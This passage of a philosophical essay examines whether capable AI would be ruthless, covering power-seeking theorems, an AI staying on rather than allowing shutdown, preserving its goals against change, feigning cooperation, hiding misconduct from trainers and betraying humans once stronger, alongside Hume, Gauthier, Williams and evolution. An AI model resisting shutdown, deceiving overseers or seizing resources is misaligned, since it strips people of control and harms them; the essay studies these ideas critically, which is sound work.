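Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the world into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action for each region. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the feasible series of actions with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

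Suppose that such an agent wants paperclips in a workshop and is indifferent to a meadow where people live. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and later yields 100. The agent loses nothing it values and gains 90 units to use in the workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a project that returns more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that if the agent has the spare resources to start one in a region to which it is indifferent, doing so never lowers its total score. If the extra resources make a better result possible elsewhere, the agent has a reason to start the project. They infer that a powerful agent would leave people alone only if it valued the state of the region they occupy, and that even then they might not be safe. The agent would trade with them only while trade gained it more resources than force would.

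Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The model is still useful for seeing what the argument assumes. Holding extra resources never leaves the agent worse off, the agent always finds the best series of actions, and the scores depend only on how things end up. An agent that objected to taking other people's land, whatever it could build there, would not fit the model, because it cares about how it gets its energy as well as how much it gets. So the model describes what an agent without that scruple would do with the meadow, but it can't show that competent agents lack scruples.

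### Counting goals

The thesis is about most goals, and making paperclips is only one of them. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a claim this broad in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple example of the idea, an AI can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose later among three others. Nobody knows how much it values any of the four outcomes, so their values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is the best choice with probability 3/4. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99/100.

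*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts a means as convergent if an agent with randomly generated goals would be likely to choose it. The paper uses random goals to represent human ignorance of the AI's goals, not to describe how engineers choose them.

The answer depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the AI could choose to shut down on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and had random preferences among those as well, there would be three outcomes on each side and the odds would be even. Turner and colleagues measure power roughly as the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent can still reach. They also prove a limit to their own thesis, which is that an action leading to more power in this sense isn't always more likely to be the best action, since gaining power can be a detour.

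The philosopher Gallow thinks this sort of reasoning supports much less than Bostrom needs. He distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and amass resources on the way. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad finds the same unsupported step in Bostrom's statement of the thesis.

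Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia and spreads probabilities over every desire she could have, without favouring any kind of outcome. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4, which depends on the AI being able to choose again later. If chance picked among the three outcomes of staying on, staying on would be worth the average of three random values, which is as likely to be lower than the value of switching off as higher.

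When there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, so it tends to be middling, whereas an act with one certain result may be worth a great deal to Sia or very little. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. This square root is 1 for one certain result and √(4 × 1/16), or 1/2, for four equally likely results. The act with the wider spread is more likely to be the best available and more likely to be the worst.

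Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, but perhaps only slightly. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that in a single choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 percent chance. Sia might even leave less to chance by ending her own existence, because a highly inventive machine makes the future harder to predict.

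Gallow finds that when Sia faces a series of choices, she is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. The bias towards more choices fits the counting argument, but having choices isn't the same as having power over people. Killing everyone would rule out every future with people in it, and an agent with random desires might want one of those futures.

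Even the tendency to keep one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Byrnes thinks that an AI that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep that goal until cancer is cured. He may be right about how planners behave even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right about what rationality requires. A program that ranks plans by how many patients they cure will rank "let someone change my goal" low if it predicts fewer cures, whether or not rationality requires that ranking.

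Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random. He thinks it is reasonable to expect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives, and also reasonable to ask why it must want anything at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends his result and holds that arguments about power-seeking may need more specific assumptions about an AI's motives and design.

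That seems right, but more realistic assumptions need not be more comforting. If desires are drawn at random over every possible state of the world, no amount of money or energy would help satisfy a vast number of them. Companies will instead pay for AIs that run factories, win customers or develop drugs over many years, and more resources would help with nearly all of that work. AIs with useful goals may therefore converge on seeking resources more than AIs with random goals would. But the same training might also teach an AI limits, and we can't learn whether it has from a theorem about random goals.

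Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on random goals either. The managers of the chemical plant chose an ordinary goal, and the town was in danger because they left something out and the program could find a plan that exploited the omission.

### Whether humans are the anomaly

Humans are the most competent minds anyone has met, and most of them are not ruthless, which is odd if competent search tends towards ruthlessness. In a later comment, topherhunt returned to this objection, arguing that the one known kind of human-level general intelligence is deeply prosocial, yet Byrnes keeps the theory as his baseline and treats humans as an anomaly he has to explain.

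topherhunt also doubts that a machine could have the feared abilities without the rest of a social mind. To deceive and outmanoeuvre whole societies, an AI would need a detailed understanding of how people think and feel. In the only examples we have, that understanding comes tangled up with empathy and moral awareness. Such a machine would have to be much more than an improved AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. topherhunt allows that the two might come apart, but objects to Byrnes's taking it for granted.

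Byrnes replies that nobody can pick a mind at random, because every mind comes from some particular process. Knowing that frogfish and humans are both animals tells us little about how a frogfish treats its neighbours. He believes that human brains also run on reinforcement learning and planning, but that evolution gave them unusual rewards, including one for other people's approval, which make most people care about others. On this account, the human example shows that a powerful search can come without ruthlessness, but not what happens when nobody supplies those rewards. In a reinforcement learning system, programmers normally write the reward function, which determines what earns reward, and training doesn't replace it with a kinder one.

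Byrnes disputes the claim that social understanding and empathy belong together by pointing out that some human sociopaths are intelligent and competent. This evidence is useful but limited, because sociopaths have most of an ordinary human brain and grow up among people. They show that a person can lose empathy and keep these abilities, but not that a machine could acquire them without ever having had anything like empathy.

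topherhunt accepted that RL agents and LLMs may differ greatly, and admitted to not having seen this clearly before, but still thought that the starting assumption needed a defence. Both sides are right about part of this. One species is a very small sample, and it can't tell us much about machines that people build in a different way. But Byrnes has no sample at all of the machines he describes. The RL agents that people have actually built are ruthless within games and narrow tasks, and he is extending the pattern to systems that could run companies and invent sciences.

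He doesn't think the human example settles how to build a kind machine, either. He says a solution probably exists, but he isn't certain because a kind mind might need a human body and a childhood among humans at human speed, which developers can't realistically provide.

Another commenter thought that the details of human brains might not matter. Humans evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and as a result most of them became good allies. If developers put AI systems under similar pressure, perhaps using other AIs as judges, they might get a similar result by a different mechanism. Byrnes answers that evolution selected the reward function itself over many generations, while AI developers usually write one and leave it fixed. Developers could presumably change this practice, but they would still have to make sure they were selecting for good allies and not for good impressions,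 which is the same problem the inspector faces.

### Whether imitation could carry restraint further

Byrnes agrees that LLMs are not ruthless by default, but he doesn't think they offer a lasting way around the problem. He expects LLMs to go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually reach superintelligence by a method that relies on search. If someone instead finds a way to push LLMs far beyond human knowledge, he thinks this would require adding so much search that they would become ruthless. He doesn't think holding back is realistic, because an AI that could invent whole fields and industries by itself would be worth a fortune to whoever built it.

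Commenters objected that he was assuming a shallow kind of imitation. Humans invented writing, so a really good imitation of humans should be able to invent similar things. Human inventors search for what works, but their feelings about other people restrain them. If an LLM could imitate the whole process, it might show the same restraint when it invents something new.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern science without an outside teacher. He thinks that LLMs as we know them could not. They can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that they can imitate how the person learns in a way that would work for a subject nobody has invented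 yet.

One commenter wondered whether careful notes might be enough, since clever people who forgot everything after an hour could perhaps still make discoveries that way. Byrnes thinks they would not be enough. He imagines people from a century before linear algebra who each work on it for an hour, then leave notes for the next person. The subject has dozens of connected ideas, and a newcomer needs far more than an hour to get used to them, so nobody would ever get far enough to add anything. He concludes that the LLMs in the box would have to keep changing their internal settings as they learned.

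There would then have to be some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that if the LLMs kept whatever seemed right to them, mistakes would build on mistakes. So ideas would have to be selected by some test of what works, which amounts to an objective, and over the centuries the influence of the original human text would fade. For example, if each round of learning added as much material as the original human text, the human share would fall to a tenth after nine rounds and to a hundredth after 99.

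A commenter who studies this kind of continual learning disputed the last step, arguing that developers could keep training the AI's character in every round. In the same calculation, if character training made up one-twentieth of each round's material, it would always make up at least one-twentieth of what the AI had learned since it entered the box. The AI could also check new habits against its existing values before adopting them, much as people do when they notice that success at a project is harming something they care about more. The commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that such methods would keep an LLM-based AI decent, but was less confident about superintelligence.

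This seems the most promising reply to Byrnes, because it offers a mechanism that could preserve restraint while the AI learns. But a twentieth of the material may be plenty or far too little, depending on how often good character conflicts with the objective behind the rest. And if the continued training rewards only the good character that trainers or the AI's own checks can detect, the AI may learn to hide its misconduct, as in the example of the chemical plant's buried pipe.

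Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by RL alone from a random starting point and it wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model had been through so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still wasn't psychopathic. He might be confused if RL gave models abilities that no amount of clever sampling could get from the original text predictor, without making them ruthless. He adds that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, since he might find a way to make sense of the result.

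## Whether self-interest or reason would restrain an amoral agent

Even if Byrnes is right that a capable AI would by default have no concern for anyone, it might still behave well. It could find that treating others decently serves its own interests, or it could think about morality until it saw a reason to care. Philosophers considered both possibilities long before computers existed, usually with a clever and selfish human in mind.

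### The sensible knave

David Hume describes a "sensible knave" near the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. He pays his debts and keeps his word, because people would otherwise stop dealing with him. But he watches for exceptions, and cheats when he can make a large profit without much damage to his society.

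Thomas Hobbes had answered a similar character, whom he called the Fool, in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a man who breaks his agreements can stay in society only if others fail to notice, and that it is foolish to count on their mistakes. Hobbes also wanted a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats. Both answers depend on cheating being risky, so they give no reason for honesty to a knave who correctly judges the risk to be small.

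Hume admits that he has no argument that would convince the knave. He says that honest people recoil from treachery, and that peace of mind and a clear conscience are worth far more than the "toys and gewgaws" gained by cheating. He adds that knaves tend to overreach: they mean to cheat in moderation, but give in to a large temptation and permanently lose their reputation. However, cheating disturbs the peace of mind only of someone who already has a conscience, and a more patient knave wouldn't overreach.

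### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to do better than Hume by defending morality as a rational and impartial limit on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists, by contrast, usually equate rationality with pursuing that interest as far as possible. Gauthier starts from the fact that when people each do what is best for themselves, they often all end up worse off than they could have been.

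In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in the desert, and he offers the only passing driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay until he gets there, and by then he will have nothing to gain by paying. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him behind. If he had been the sort of person who keeps such promises, both of them would have gained.

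Gauthier calls an agent like the stranded man a straightforward maximizer, meaning one that always takes the action that best serves its own interests, given what others do. A constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually useful agreements with anyone it expects to keep them too, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. Two knaves who trade every week may deal honestly while each wants the next trade, but each will cheat in what it knows is the last one. Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will be honest even in the last trade, because protecting a reputation isn't their only reason for keeping agreements.

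Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes Gauthier's reasoning about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see, as a contest between two arguments. The first favours straightforward maximization because an agent does better by cheating whatever the other party does, and the second favours constraint. Gauthier rejects the first because it holds other people's behaviour fixed. If they can see an agent's disposition, their behaviour depends on it, and no one will cooperate with a known cheat.

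Gauthier calls real people "translucent" rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly, and he works out how good that judgement has to be. In his model, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. If neither party cooperates, each gets u′, and if both do, each gets u″, which is between u′ and 1. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate is p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, the chance that the constrained maximizer is taken in and exploited is q. In all other encounters, nobody cooperates and both get u′.

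A constrained maximizer can therefore count on u′ as a baseline. It gains u″ − u′ when it meets its own kind and they recognise each other, and it loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. Its expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer starts from the same baseline and gains 1 − u′ whenever it exploits a constrained maximizer, so it can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

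Constraint pays better if the first sum is larger than the second. Removing the shared u′ and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second is the risk of meeting cheats, which grows as constrained maximizers get rarer. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained, the terms are 2 and 1, so constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a cheat. If only a tenth of the population are constrained, they must be more than 11 times as likely.

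The table gives the expected payoffs for four levels of insight, with the same values of u′ and u″ and a population that is half constrained.

| How well agents read each other | p | q | Constrained maximizer | Straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.33 |
| Well | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.43** | 0.40 |
| Poorly | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.47** |
| Not at all, and constrained agents trust everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | **0.67** |

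If agents can't read each other and constrained maximizers trust nobody, everyone gets 0.33 and the two dispositions look the same.

The derivation's weak point is that it treats r as a fixed fact about the population. If agents read each other well, as in the second row, constraint is the better choice only when more than a third of the population are already constrained. An agent that expects fewer will stay a straightforward maximizer, and if everyone reasons that way, constrained maximizers never become common. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective as an account of strategic choice. He argues that it works only for a single newcomer joining a population of simple rule-followers, not for a group of rational agents who are all choosing whether to be constrained.

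Critics have also attacked the inference that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In another of Parfit's cases, an armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make the mad things he does under its influence rational. Similarly, it might be rational to become someone who keeps promises even at a loss, but not rational to keep a promise at a loss. This objection matters to Gauthier, who wants to show that morality is rational, but it matters less for predicting what an agent will do. A machine that gained by rewriting itself into a reliable promise-keeper would then keep its promises, whether or not keeping them was rational.

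According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's 2013 account starts with "rational cooperators" instead of the maximizers who accept constraints in his earlier work. Rational cooperators look for outcomes in which no party could be made better off without making another worse off. Gauthier changes what it means for these agents to act rationally, but gives them no new motive besides self-interest. A straightforward maximizer could agree that it isn't rational in the new sense and keep maximizing.

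### When one side is opaque or much stronger

Gauthier's condition assumes that agents are about equally good at reading each other. But an AI might understand people very well while they can hardly read it at all. Suppose everyone it meets is a constrained maximizer who always recognises a sincere cooperator. With the same payoffs as before, the AI earns 2/3 each time if it is sincere, and 1 − 2d/3 on average if it pretends, where d is the probability that people see through a pretender. The AI does better by being sincere only if people catch pretenders more than half the time. If they catch one in ten, pretending earns it about 0.93.

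An AI could be transparent. Engineers can copy it and test the copies in ways that nobody could test a human business partner, and two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code. This mutual inspection would give the AIs a reason to keep their agreements with each other, but it wouldn't help people who couldn't follow it.

A large difference in strength is worse because it changes the payoffs. An agent that can take most of what it wants by force loses little when cooperation breaks down. If its u′ rises from 1/3 to 0.6, with everything else unchanged, the ratio p/q needed to make constraint worthwhile rises from 3 to 15. If u′ reaches u″, the agent gains nothing from cooperating, and no ratio would make constraint worthwhile.

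Hume also saw this problem. He imagined a rational species living among humans that was too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its anger. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people wouldn't, strictly speaking, owe them justice, because justice exists for its usefulness to all parties. In the AI case, people would be the weak species, and an amoral agent would lack the gentleness that Hume relied on.

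Gauthier does bar people from bargaining with advantages they gained by making others worse off. A slave-owner, for example, can't fairly offer to stop the beatings in return for willing work. But it isn't clear why an agent that cares only about its own gain would accept this rule before any agreement exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for theories of this type. If the starting position includes moral rules, the agreement no longer explains where morality comes from. Without those rules, each party gets what its threats can win, in John Rawls's phrase "to each according to his threat advantage". The same entry notes that the agreement includes only those who can contribute something, or at least cause trouble, which may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

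A constrained maximizer is hard to classify as either conscientious or prudent. It keeps agreements even when it could gain by secretly breaking them, which the knave never does. But it became that kind of agent for its own advantage, and it has no reason to spare anyone whose cooperation it doesn't need.

### Cooperation without kindness

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has raised a related hope about AI. He can perhaps imagine a world of brilliant machines, each with its own silly goal, but he can't imagine them all failing to notice that "ruthlessly undercutting one another at every turn is a suboptimal equilibrium". In a suboptimal equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing course alone, though everyone could do better by changing together.

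Byrnes agrees that such machines would probably cooperate, but denies that they would need kindness to do it. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he gives the example of companies, which cooperate all the time even though they don't care about each other's profits for their own sake. They write detailed contracts, put money in escrow, check each other's audited accounts and ask around about a partner's record.

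He concedes that real concern for each other would save partners trouble, because without it they need lawyers every time something changes. In theory, two companies would both gain if each could be made to care about the other's profits to a precisely chosen degree. But agents can be stuck in a bad equilibrium even when they recognize it, if it is the only stable one. He also thinks that advanced AIs could find substitutes for concern, such as jointly designing a successor that both would trust with their resources. For example, a machine that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples could build a third machine that made both.

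Agents may also agree that fighting is wasteful and still fight over the terms of peace. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, traces the danger of conflict between powerful AIs to bargaining problems, in which agents prefer different efficient outcomes. Suppose A could gain at most 60 from a joint project and B at most 30, and each tenth of its maximum that one gives up lets the other gain a tenth more of its own. Gauthier's 1986 rule minimizes the largest proportional sacrifice, so each gives up half, and A gains 30 and B gains 15. A rule of equal gains would give them 20 each. Neither division wastes anything. But if A has bound itself to refuse anything less than 30, and B to refuse anything less than 20, they will get nothing, however intelligent they are.

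Byrnes's comparison with companies makes cooperation look more secure than it may be. Courts and police more powerful than the companies restrain them, as do the consciences of their own staff. Byrnes acknowledges part of this in a footnote, where he says he is thinking mainly of large businesses in the United States, where people trust the courts to enforce contracts. In countries without such institutions, people forming a joint venture first share drinks and meet each other's families, looking for signs of the personal attachment that his amoral agents lack.

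### Whether prudence survives a shift in power

Byrnes expects AIs without built-in kindness to cooperate with people while it is in their interest, and then to "stab humans in the back as soon as the situation changes". A simple model of repeated dealings supports the claim that their cooperation would depend on their interests. Suppose two parties trade repeatedly, and if either cheats, the other never cooperates with it again. After each deal, the chance of another is c. A cheat gets 1 now and u′ in every later deal, while an honest partner gets u″ each time. Honesty gives a higher expected total if c is greater than (1 − u″)/(1 − u′).

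With u′ at 1/3 and u″ at 2/3, a party will stay honest if the chance of another deal is above one half. If it grows stronger and its u′ rises to 0.6, that chance must be above 83 percent. Once its u′ reaches 2/3, it has no reason to stay honest. Its character has not changed, and its long record of honest dealing was never evidence of what it would do at that point. Similarly, a small manufacturer's biggest customer may stop dealing honestly with it after working out how to make the part itself.

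Two readers of the economist Caplan's short 2016 reply to Yudkowsky disagreed about whether other AIs would keep an amoral agent in check. One suggested that AIs will live in a society with something like an Interpol that hunts down dangerous members, so a clever paperclip maximizer would cooperate rather than risk being shut down. The other agreed that a police force might protect AIs from each other, but pointed out that no human Interpol protects squirrels and cockroaches. Such a force would benefit people only if it had some reason to enforce rules on their behalf.

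Caplan accepts Yudkowsky's claim that AIs are not "automatically nice", but considers it a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is, including humanity. He sees a better reason in the real chance that AIs will be dangerously unpleasant, because governments will build such AIs on purpose, but he finds this no more frightening than the unpleasant governments that already exist. The comparison is fair while AIs remain about as powerful as governments. Even a brutal government needs soldiers, taxpayers and engineers, which gives it some reason to keep them alive and fed. As another reader pointed out, humans depend on one another, and an AI that didn't depend on people would lack that reason to be nice to them.

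An agent that expected to become powerful might still want to bind itself while it was weak, as the man in the desert should have done. It could promise people a good life later in return for their help now, and rewrite its goals so that it would keep the promise. This would work only if people could tell a real change from a pretended one. Otherwise the agent could get the same help by pretending, without binding itself.

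### The amoralist

Byrnes argues that if nothing in an AI's code or training would make it kind, reasoning won't either. The only other explanation he sees for kindness in such an AI is coincidence, which he thinks is absurd.

Bernard Williams examined the human version in *Morality* (1972). His amoralist is a man who sees no reason to do anything for others and asks why he should. Asking him "What if everyone behaved like that?" doesn't help, because he knows they won't. Williams thinks he can be consistent, but only if he doesn't complain that others treat him unjustly, or admire himself for having the courage to live as he does while the rest are cowards, because both thoughts depend on the morality he rejects. He is making a mistake if he keeps thinking this way, but otherwise he lacks concern for others without being inconsistent.

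Williams then points out that most people who seem amoral do care a little about someone. He imagines a gangster who is fond of his mother, his child or his mistress, and who sometimes helps them because they need help and not because he will gain by it. This man already knows what it is to act for another person's sake. Bringing him into morality would mean extending his sympathy to more people, which may be very hard but doesn't require an entirely new kind of thought. Williams thinks it would be idiotic to try to argue a man into morality if he has no such concern for anyone. He adds that this is no defect in morality, which never depended on being able to persuade such people.

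On this view, argument could perhaps increase an AI's concern for its users if the AI already had a trace of it, but could not create that concern in an AI that had none.

Whether the amoralist can really judge his own acts to be wrong depends on how moral judgement is connected to motivation. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith observes that if a good and strong-willed person is about to vote for one party and an argument convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other, her motivation normally changes too. He concludes that anyone who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, unless he is being irrational in practice, for example through depression or weakness of will. Smith argues that someone who uses moral words correctly but is never moved by them may not fully understand them, just as a person blind from birth may not fully understand colour words even if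 he has learned to apply them reliably by using a machine.

David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), thinks this dismisses the amoralist too quickly. People can apparently imagine someone who fully understands that stealing is wrong and still asks why he should care. Brink thinks that whether moral judgements motivate people depends on those people's psychology, including their desires. The link between judgement and motivation may be very reliable among humans without being part of what a moral judgement is.

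Yudkowsky's list, to which Caplan replied, includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is Smith's side of this dispute, but it would give less protection than its place on the list suggests. If Smith is right, an AI that stated correct moral verdicts and ignored them would either be irrational or not be making moral judgements at all, but it could still harm people.

### Whether amorality is inconsistent

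Followers of Kant argue, more ambitiously, that an agent that reasons at all has already committed itself to respecting others. Christine Korsgaard gives an influential version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Humans can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons, and she thinks these come from how they see themselves. A woman may have one reason to stay up late because she is a mother and another because she is a doctor. She could give up either role, but she needs some such identity to have any reason to act. According to Korsgaard, that need comes from being a reflective creature, so anyone who treats their own reasons as real must value their own humanity. They must then value it in others too, because reasons are public and can't belong to only one person. If a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did the same to you,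 she argues, you can't hear the question as mere noise. You realize that you would object, and that you would think your objection gave the tormentor a reason to stop.

If this argument works, the amoralist contradicts himself, and so makes a mistake by a standard he can't disown. G. A. Cohen replied in the same book with the example of an idealized Mafioso, who lives by a code of strength and honour and takes it as seriously as anyone takes morality. His identity gives him reasons to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepts that his code binds him in a way, but says that if he reflected far enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give it up.

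The step from having reasons to care about oneself to having reasons to care about others is probably the hardest to defend. A selfish man can value his own ability to choose because all his projects depend on it, and expect you to value yours for the same reason, without thinking that your ability makes any claim on him. He can likewise understand that you have a reason to want your pain to stop while denying that he has any reason to want that too.

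A paperclip maximizer seems to escape the argument even earlier. It doesn't have to regard itself as the source of anything's value, because it protects itself only as a tool for making paperclips. A Kantian might answer that it isn't an agent in the full sense, since it never asks whether paperclips are worth making. David Enoch replies to this kind of answer in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). If being an agent requires certain commitments, someone can say he is happy to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but without those commitments. The Kantian would then need to show him why he should care about being an agent, which is the same sort of problem as showing the amoralist why he should care about being moral.

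### Whether a clever mind would discover moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some of them argue that a superintelligence would discover truths of mathematics and physics that humans have missed, so it should also discover that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter much. They add that a rational mind would act on that knowledge. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more cautious version of this argument. In the usual story, the paperclip maximizer knows more moral philosophy than any human, if only to deceive people better, yet never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

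Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire seems to support the realist. A man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people find this crazy, not just unusual, which suggests that some goals are irrational in themselves. Wanting only paperclips may be another such goal.

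But Parfit makes it clear that the man knows all the relevant facts. He knows that the pain will hurt as much on Tuesday, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. If he makes an error, it is that he knows these facts and still doesn't respond to the reason they give him. Greater intelligence would help him predict the pain more accurately and schedule his operations more cleverly, but nothing in the example implies that it would make him care about pain on Tuesdays.

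The hopeful conclusion also assumes that the AI would find the moral facts, and it may not find them the way it finds mathematical ones. If a machine gets its arithmetic wrong, its factories fail and it makes fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to correct the error. It wouldn't make fewer paperclips because it was wrong about whether suffering matters. It could try to make its moral beliefs consistent with each other, but several very different moral outlooks might each be coherent, and the one it reached might depend on where it started. Even if it discovered that suffering is bad, that wouldn't necessarily reassure people, since it might also discover that something else matters more than their survival.

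So a realist can say that the amoral agent makes a mistake, either because it has missed a fact or because the fact doesn't move it as it should. The agent might agree with all this and still want only paperclips. Byrnes claims that something similar happens with human sociopaths. He recalls reading that appeals to their better nature fail, and that sociopaths learn from these appeals how other people think and get better at manipulating them. Programmes that appeal to their wish to stay out of prison seem to do some good. He isn't certain where he read that appeals to their better nature backfire, and this claim shows at most that one kind of human is hard to persuade.

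### Only a flag to fight for

Byrnes is a moral antirealist, who denies that there are moral facts of the kind realists describe. nostalgebraist thinks that people with this view can't make sense of their own struggle against amoral AI. He compares them to a soldier who says he would be waving a different flag if he had been born in another country, but who still kills for the one he has. The soldier admits, "I cannot argue with the enemy, for there is no argument in my favor." Nothing he could show the enemy would make them see the value of what he defends, so he can only shoot. Eventually he wishes he were allowed to give the flag up.

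In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes accepts nearly all of this description. He writes that he would value causing pain if he had been born a sadistic sociopath. He wasn't, so he values the absence of pain, and he is proud to wave that flag. He only fails to understand the soldier's wish to be rid of the flag, because he can't see why anyone would want to give up what they care about most. He suspects that nostalgebraist uses "good" for whatever would motivate every intelligent being on reflection, and he believes that nothing in the universe is good in that sense. He uses the word for a group of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and an end to suffering, and he admits that he has this list rather than another because he is human.

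The soldier's position is bleaker than antirealism requires. Antirealists can still argue with anyone who shares some of their concerns, such as Williams's gangster, and show people that they have their facts wrong or that their own aims conflict. They can also make deals with opponents who share none of their concerns, if each side needs something from the other. Byrnes says that he doesn't want to kill sadistic sociopaths, only to stop them from getting what they want.

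Force is the only option left against an agent that has no concerns an argument could appeal to and no need for a deal. If moral realism is true, a realist who met a paperclip maximizer like this could truthfully tell it that it was wrong about what matters, but he would still have to find a way to stop it.

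## Restraint and conscience in living things

If argument can't create concern for others in an agent that has none, human concern must have some other source. Evolution is the obvious candidate, but it has also produced animals that seem to lack such concern, such as sharks and tapeworms. Natural selection also looks single-minded, because a gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more descendants, whatever they do to anyone else. It doesn't follow that every organism is a ruthless pursuer of descendants, or that human kindness is a disguise or a malfunction.

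### Selection for fitness doesn't make fitness a goal

In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, so they resembled a very large female. The males were attracted to colour and texture, which had been a reliable guide to females until people began throwing bottles out of cars. They were not pursuing the goal of having descendants, because a beetle with that goal would have given up on the bottles.

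Biologists use "fitness" for an organism's success in leaving offspring. Beetles can't perceive their fitness or work out which actions would raise it, so selection could only favour responses to things they can perceive. Humans can understand fitness, but few pursue it. If they did, men would compete to donate sperm, and couples who could afford another child would not use contraception. People want sex, food, company, the respect of others and the welfare of their own children. In the environments where these desires evolved, people who had them tended to reproduce. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides therefore describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness.

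Biologists still often reason as if an animal were an agent trying to reproduce, and this often predicts its behaviour well. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when they are justified in doing so. His main condition is that the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a common end instead of working against one another. A heron's long neck, sharp eyes and patience all help it catch fish, which helps it survive and breed.

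Part of an animal's DNA can spread at the expense of its other genes. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. A male with one copy would ordinarily pass it to half his offspring, but it impairs the sperm that lack it, so he may pass it to more than 90 percent. Males that inherit two copies are usually sterile or die as embryos. The spread of the t haplotype can't be explained by any goal of the whole mouse.

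Even an organism with unity of purpose needn't be single-minded. The heron has separate drives to eat, to avoid danger and to mate, and it will abandon a fish if an eagle appears. Its "goal" of reproducing is a biologist's summary of what those drives achieved in the past, and it stops predicting behaviour when the surroundings change, as it did for the beetles. Evolution therefore gives little support to the idea that agents are naturally single-minded. But an animal with many drives might still be ruthless in satisfying all of them.

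### Why rivals hold back

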